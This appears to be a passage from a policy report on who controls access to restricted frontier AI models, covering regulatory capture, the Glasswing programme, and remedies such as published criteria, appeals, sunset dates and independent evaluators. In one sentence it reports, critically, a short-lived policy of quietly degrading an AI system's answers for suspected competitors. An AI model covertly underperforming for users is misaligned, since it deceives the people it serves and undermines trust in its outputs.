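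Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal court then put the label on hold. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that visits to Anthropic's Claude website rose from 203 million in January to 722 million in March. The label evidently did not drive most consumers away, and the publicity may have attracted some. But website visits are only a rough test of how official disapproval affects demand, because about four fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and programmers. A company that sells to the Pentagon has much more reason to care about such a label than an ordinary consumer does.

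### The power to refuse

A gatekeeper would be abusing its power if its refusals depended more on its own interests than on the risk each applicant posed. Outsiders could test this only with records of who applied, who was accepted and why. Without such records, they have to rely on a few cases.

The most troubling case is Anthropic's short-lived policy of quietly worsening answers for people who seemed to be training a competing system. Its exclusion of Chinese companies is easier to defend as a security measure. Anthropic did not offer its services in China, and in September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. That was seven months before Glasswing, so the restriction was not a way to favor some Glasswing applicants over others. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive shows that a government can use the same kind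 of power against a leading developer.

A gatekeeper's power also depends on the alternatives. In April, *The Inference Bottleneck* described Mythos as a near-monopoly on cybersecurity benchmarks. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone with enough hardware could run, had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. The power that came with April's model was therefore short-lived, but a developer can renew it by continuing to produce better restricted models. Customers who depend on access to the next model may hesitate to criticise the developer or build a rival product, and this hesitation would not appear in a record of refusals.

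### Regulatory capture

Many people hope a public regulator would be a fairer gatekeeper than a company. The usual objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that industry didn't influence.

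Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none, and most did not think American AI policy was already captured by industry. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition. One think-tank executive said that AI companies were not seeking protection from competition because they had not yet turned their technology into successful products. That reason is now much weaker. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more.

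Research on public statements also finds more pressure for weak rules than for strict ones. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. Many of the 249 cases would count only as attempts at influence under the stricter definition.

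In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. The researchers found little evidence that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but noted that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. Private briefings, such as the White House's in August, produce no public comments, so this method cannot measure their influence.

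Opinions differ on how much more prone AI is to regulatory capture than other industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers it especially prone because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It expects a central regulator to face pressure instead from many professions that AI threatens, including teaching, medicine and law. A regulator that gave in to them would protect incumbents outside the AI industry.

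The American government did not behave like a captured regulator when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The settlement is harder to judge, because the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised should improve the government's tests but also make the testers depend on a company they are supposed to assess. Liu also warns that without published criteria for choosing trusted partners, firms may become partners through existing relationships with officials or developers.

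### When oversight falls on the leaders

Oversight could also weaken the leading developers if it applies only above a threshold, because developers below it can copy the leaders' methods and release their own models without the same paperwork. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time, so that the rules cover only a small number of frontier systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends burdens proportionate to risk and to the resources of those who have to comply. It notes that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train.

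Something like this happened in 2026, when the US government delayed the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by less than three weeks each while Moonshot and Z.ai published weights on their own schedules. But the delays were too short to explain how quickly the Chinese developers caught up. Stronger evidence would be customers switching from a leading developer whose release was delayed to an unregulated developer that was behind, and staying there.

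An exemption may also help a developer catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Under the proposal for a rising threshold, only developers that take part in the scheme would receive the latest AI chips, and only those that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. A company that had grown below the threshold would then need official approval just as it was about to challenge the leaders.

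Restrictions can therefore burden the leading developers and still favour the largest customers. Microsoft, for instance, sends its own models for government testing and received early access to Anthropic's. Researchers would have to study the markets for both developing and using models to find out who gains overall.

### Matching remedies to the problem

Two proposals address much of this question. Liu's memo concerns the American order. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's 2024 paper on model access governance covers access decisions more generally, with recommendations for both developers and governments.

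| Route to entrenchment | Remedies that address it most directly |
|---|---|
| Early use by chosen firms | Published criteria; a date on which access widens |
| Compliance costs | Publicly funded evaluators; published rules |
| Official approval | Published criteria; evaluators independent of developers |
| Power to refuse or withdraw | Reasons and appeals; protected access for researchers; more than one gatekeeper |

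### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

In a Federation of American Scientists memo, Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. A partner would need to have a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure, keep its access secure, and be willing to log what it does. The public benefit would also have to match the partner's commercial advantage. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify a firm, but could not be the reason for choosing it. Liu estimates that the criteria would cost $2.5 million to write and under $1 million a year to maintain.

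Liu's precedent, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is a failure. CISA set it up in 2021 to bring companies and government together, but never published clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee told the agency to explain how others could join. Five of the nine founding companies that Liu lists (Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. Favouritism could explain the overlap, but so could the fact that these companies run much of the world's digital infrastructure.

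Published criteria can still favour the same firms. A rural hospital with two computer technicians may fail the security requirement even though it badly needs help. Nobody has a good way to weigh a firm's commercial advantage against the public benefit. Some applicants will need money or technical support as well as clear rules. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* makes a similar point about volunteer maintainers, who need free access, or the best tools will go only to organisations with "the cash and the headcount".

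Criteria also do little for applicants who cannot find out how the gatekeeper applied them. Kembery and colleagues want developers to publish their criteria for widening, withdrawing and refusing access, and governments to consider how to help people who lose it. Neither Liu nor Kembery and colleagues propose an appeals process. A simple one would require the gatekeeper to give written reasons and let someone else reconsider the decision within a fixed time.

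Approvals of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits offer precedents. Tech Policy Press points out that they involve some mix of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. Anthropic's injunction against the Defense Department's label shows that a court can suspend an official decision about an AI company, even when officials justify it on national security grounds. But a firm left off a list under Executive Order 14409 could not sue under the order.

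Detailed reasons for a refusal could also show an attacker what to fake in the next application. A gatekeeper could show the sensitive part only to the person who hears the appeal, but then the applicant couldn't answer it. If appeals are slow or need lawyers, large companies will use them most.

### A date on which access widens

A restriction with no end date can outlast the danger that justified it. Officials or developers could set a date on which access widens unless they publish reasons for renewing the restriction. Liu wants regular reviews of each trusted partner, and Kembery and colleagues want published conditions for widening access, but neither proposal includes a date on which access would widen automatically.

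*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to estimate how long the exclusive period should last. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best length was about 168 days, which reduced the frequency of attacks in the paper's model from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Counting from Glasswing's launch on 7 April, 168 days ended on 22 September. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. The estimate depends on assumptions about the losses from delay and the number of vulnerabilities, so it supports setting an end date more strongly than it supports any particular date.

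Mosk explains that security researchers who report a flaw commonly give the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the details become public. The deadline works because someone other than the vendor has the information and can publish it. By contrast, a developer that promises to widen access to its own model can break the promise unless a regulator or a contract stops it.

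Renewals could become routine, especially if officials expect to be blamed for an attack but not for a delay. The date could also come too soon. Well after the 168 days ended, maintainers had still not fixed most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The first date should therefore trigger a step the developer can reverse, such as admitting more users to a hosted model, rather than publication of the weights.

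### Evaluators who do not depend on developers

Liu objects that the NSA both helps write the government's secret test and decides which models have crossed the threshold, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Developers can't see the tests or check that officials treat every company alike, so some may decide that a voluntary review isn't worth the trouble.

Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or non-profits typically run these centres, whose contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. A centre would report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The first year would cost about $30–75 million.

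The precedent for separating technical assessment from approval is FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. Accredited assessors test each service and write a report, and an official at a government agency decides whether to accept the risk. Because the findings are on record, an official would have to explain any decision to ignore them.

The proposed assessors would be much more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as dependent on federal support and tied to their sponsoring agencies by long-term relationships. The Defense Department sponsors the centres that Liu names, and the NSA belongs to the same department. The assessors could therefore help prevent capture by industry, but would be a weak check on a government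 that wanted to punish or favour a particular developer. Their reports would also be classified, so customers still could not tell what official approval meant.

Public funding would cover the cost of the test for small developers, but they would still need staff to prepare the model and answer the assessors' questions.

### Protecting outside researchers

A company may deny researchers access to its model, or revoke it, because their findings could embarrass the company or help its competitors. Protected access would prevent this. Kembery and colleagues argue that safety researchers need deep access while models are still fairly low-risk, because later findings may come too late. They also warn that limits on fine-tuning could leave out people who want to improve a model in languages it handles badly.

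Outside researchers who do not get the best tools may take their work elsewhere. In Mosk's study, independent researchers who look for software flaws had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They stayed in the profession, and the other companies benefited. But the Glasswing firms, which make some of the world's most important software, lost part of their independent scrutiny. Their own teams found more flaws, which may make up for the loss, but a company's staff have less freedom to publish what they find.

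The archives of health data described earlier show that a body can vet researchers without judging whether their results will be welcome. A similar body for AI could fail if attackers posed as researchers, or if companies granted access but too little computing power to use it. Researchers' financial dependence on companies is another weakness. In 10 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named academia as a channel of industry influence, partly because university laboratories rely on companies for computing power. A researcher who expects to need free credits from Anthropic may be less critical of the company, so the credits would have to come from someone else.

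### More than one gatekeeper

*Both eyes open* (2023) defends regulatory markets, in which many private regulators with overlapping responsibilities oversee AI companies. Winning over all of them would be harder for a company than winning over one public agency. The paper concedes that companies might reward regulators for approving their systems, and that it has no solution to regulatory capture.

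The system for recording software flaws is a working example. Each disclosed flaw normally gets a standard identifier, and many large vendors issue identifiers for their own products. If a vendor ignores a report, the researcher can get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation. In Mosk's data, one independent issuer, VulDB, assigned 44 percent of the identifiers for flaws in Chinese firms' products.

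Issuing an unnecessary identifier does little harm, but giving an attacker access to a dangerous model could do a lot. If each gatekeeper wrongly refuses one honest applicant in five and wrongly admits one attacker in fifty, adding a second independent gatekeeper who can also grant access means that only one honest applicant in 25 is refused by both, but it almost doubles an attacker's chance of getting in. A second gatekeeper is probably worth adding for routine defensive work, but probably not for capabilities that could help someone attack power grids.

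The gatekeepers also have to be independent in practice. A defender whom Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI, which provides some protection. If both companies relied on the same officials to judge their most sensitive applicants, a refusal from one would amount to a refusal from both. And even if several outside bodies decided who gets access, they could not grant access to a model that its developer had stopped offering.

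### Asymmetries that would remain

These remedies would help the rural hospital meet the criteria, give refused applicants a fair hearing, preserve researchers' access, and bring the model to more people on the promised date. Even if they all work, the first partners will keep the repairs they have made and the skills their staff have learned. Customers will still send their prompts to a company whose own use of the model they cannot see, and the government will still know things about the model that it will not publish.

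Firms in Russia and China would still be excluded, however safe an individual firm may be, because Anthropic restricts access by country and ownership. Many American officials would call this the purpose of the restriction. When a hospital runs Chinese software, the software's maintainers cannot use the best American tools to repair it.

The developer would also keep the earliest access. It can use a new model to improve its products and help build the next one before any outsider knows the new model exists. The White House's unpublished framework would limit employees' use of the model, but reportedly only during a short review just before launch, so it would do little to reduce this advantage.
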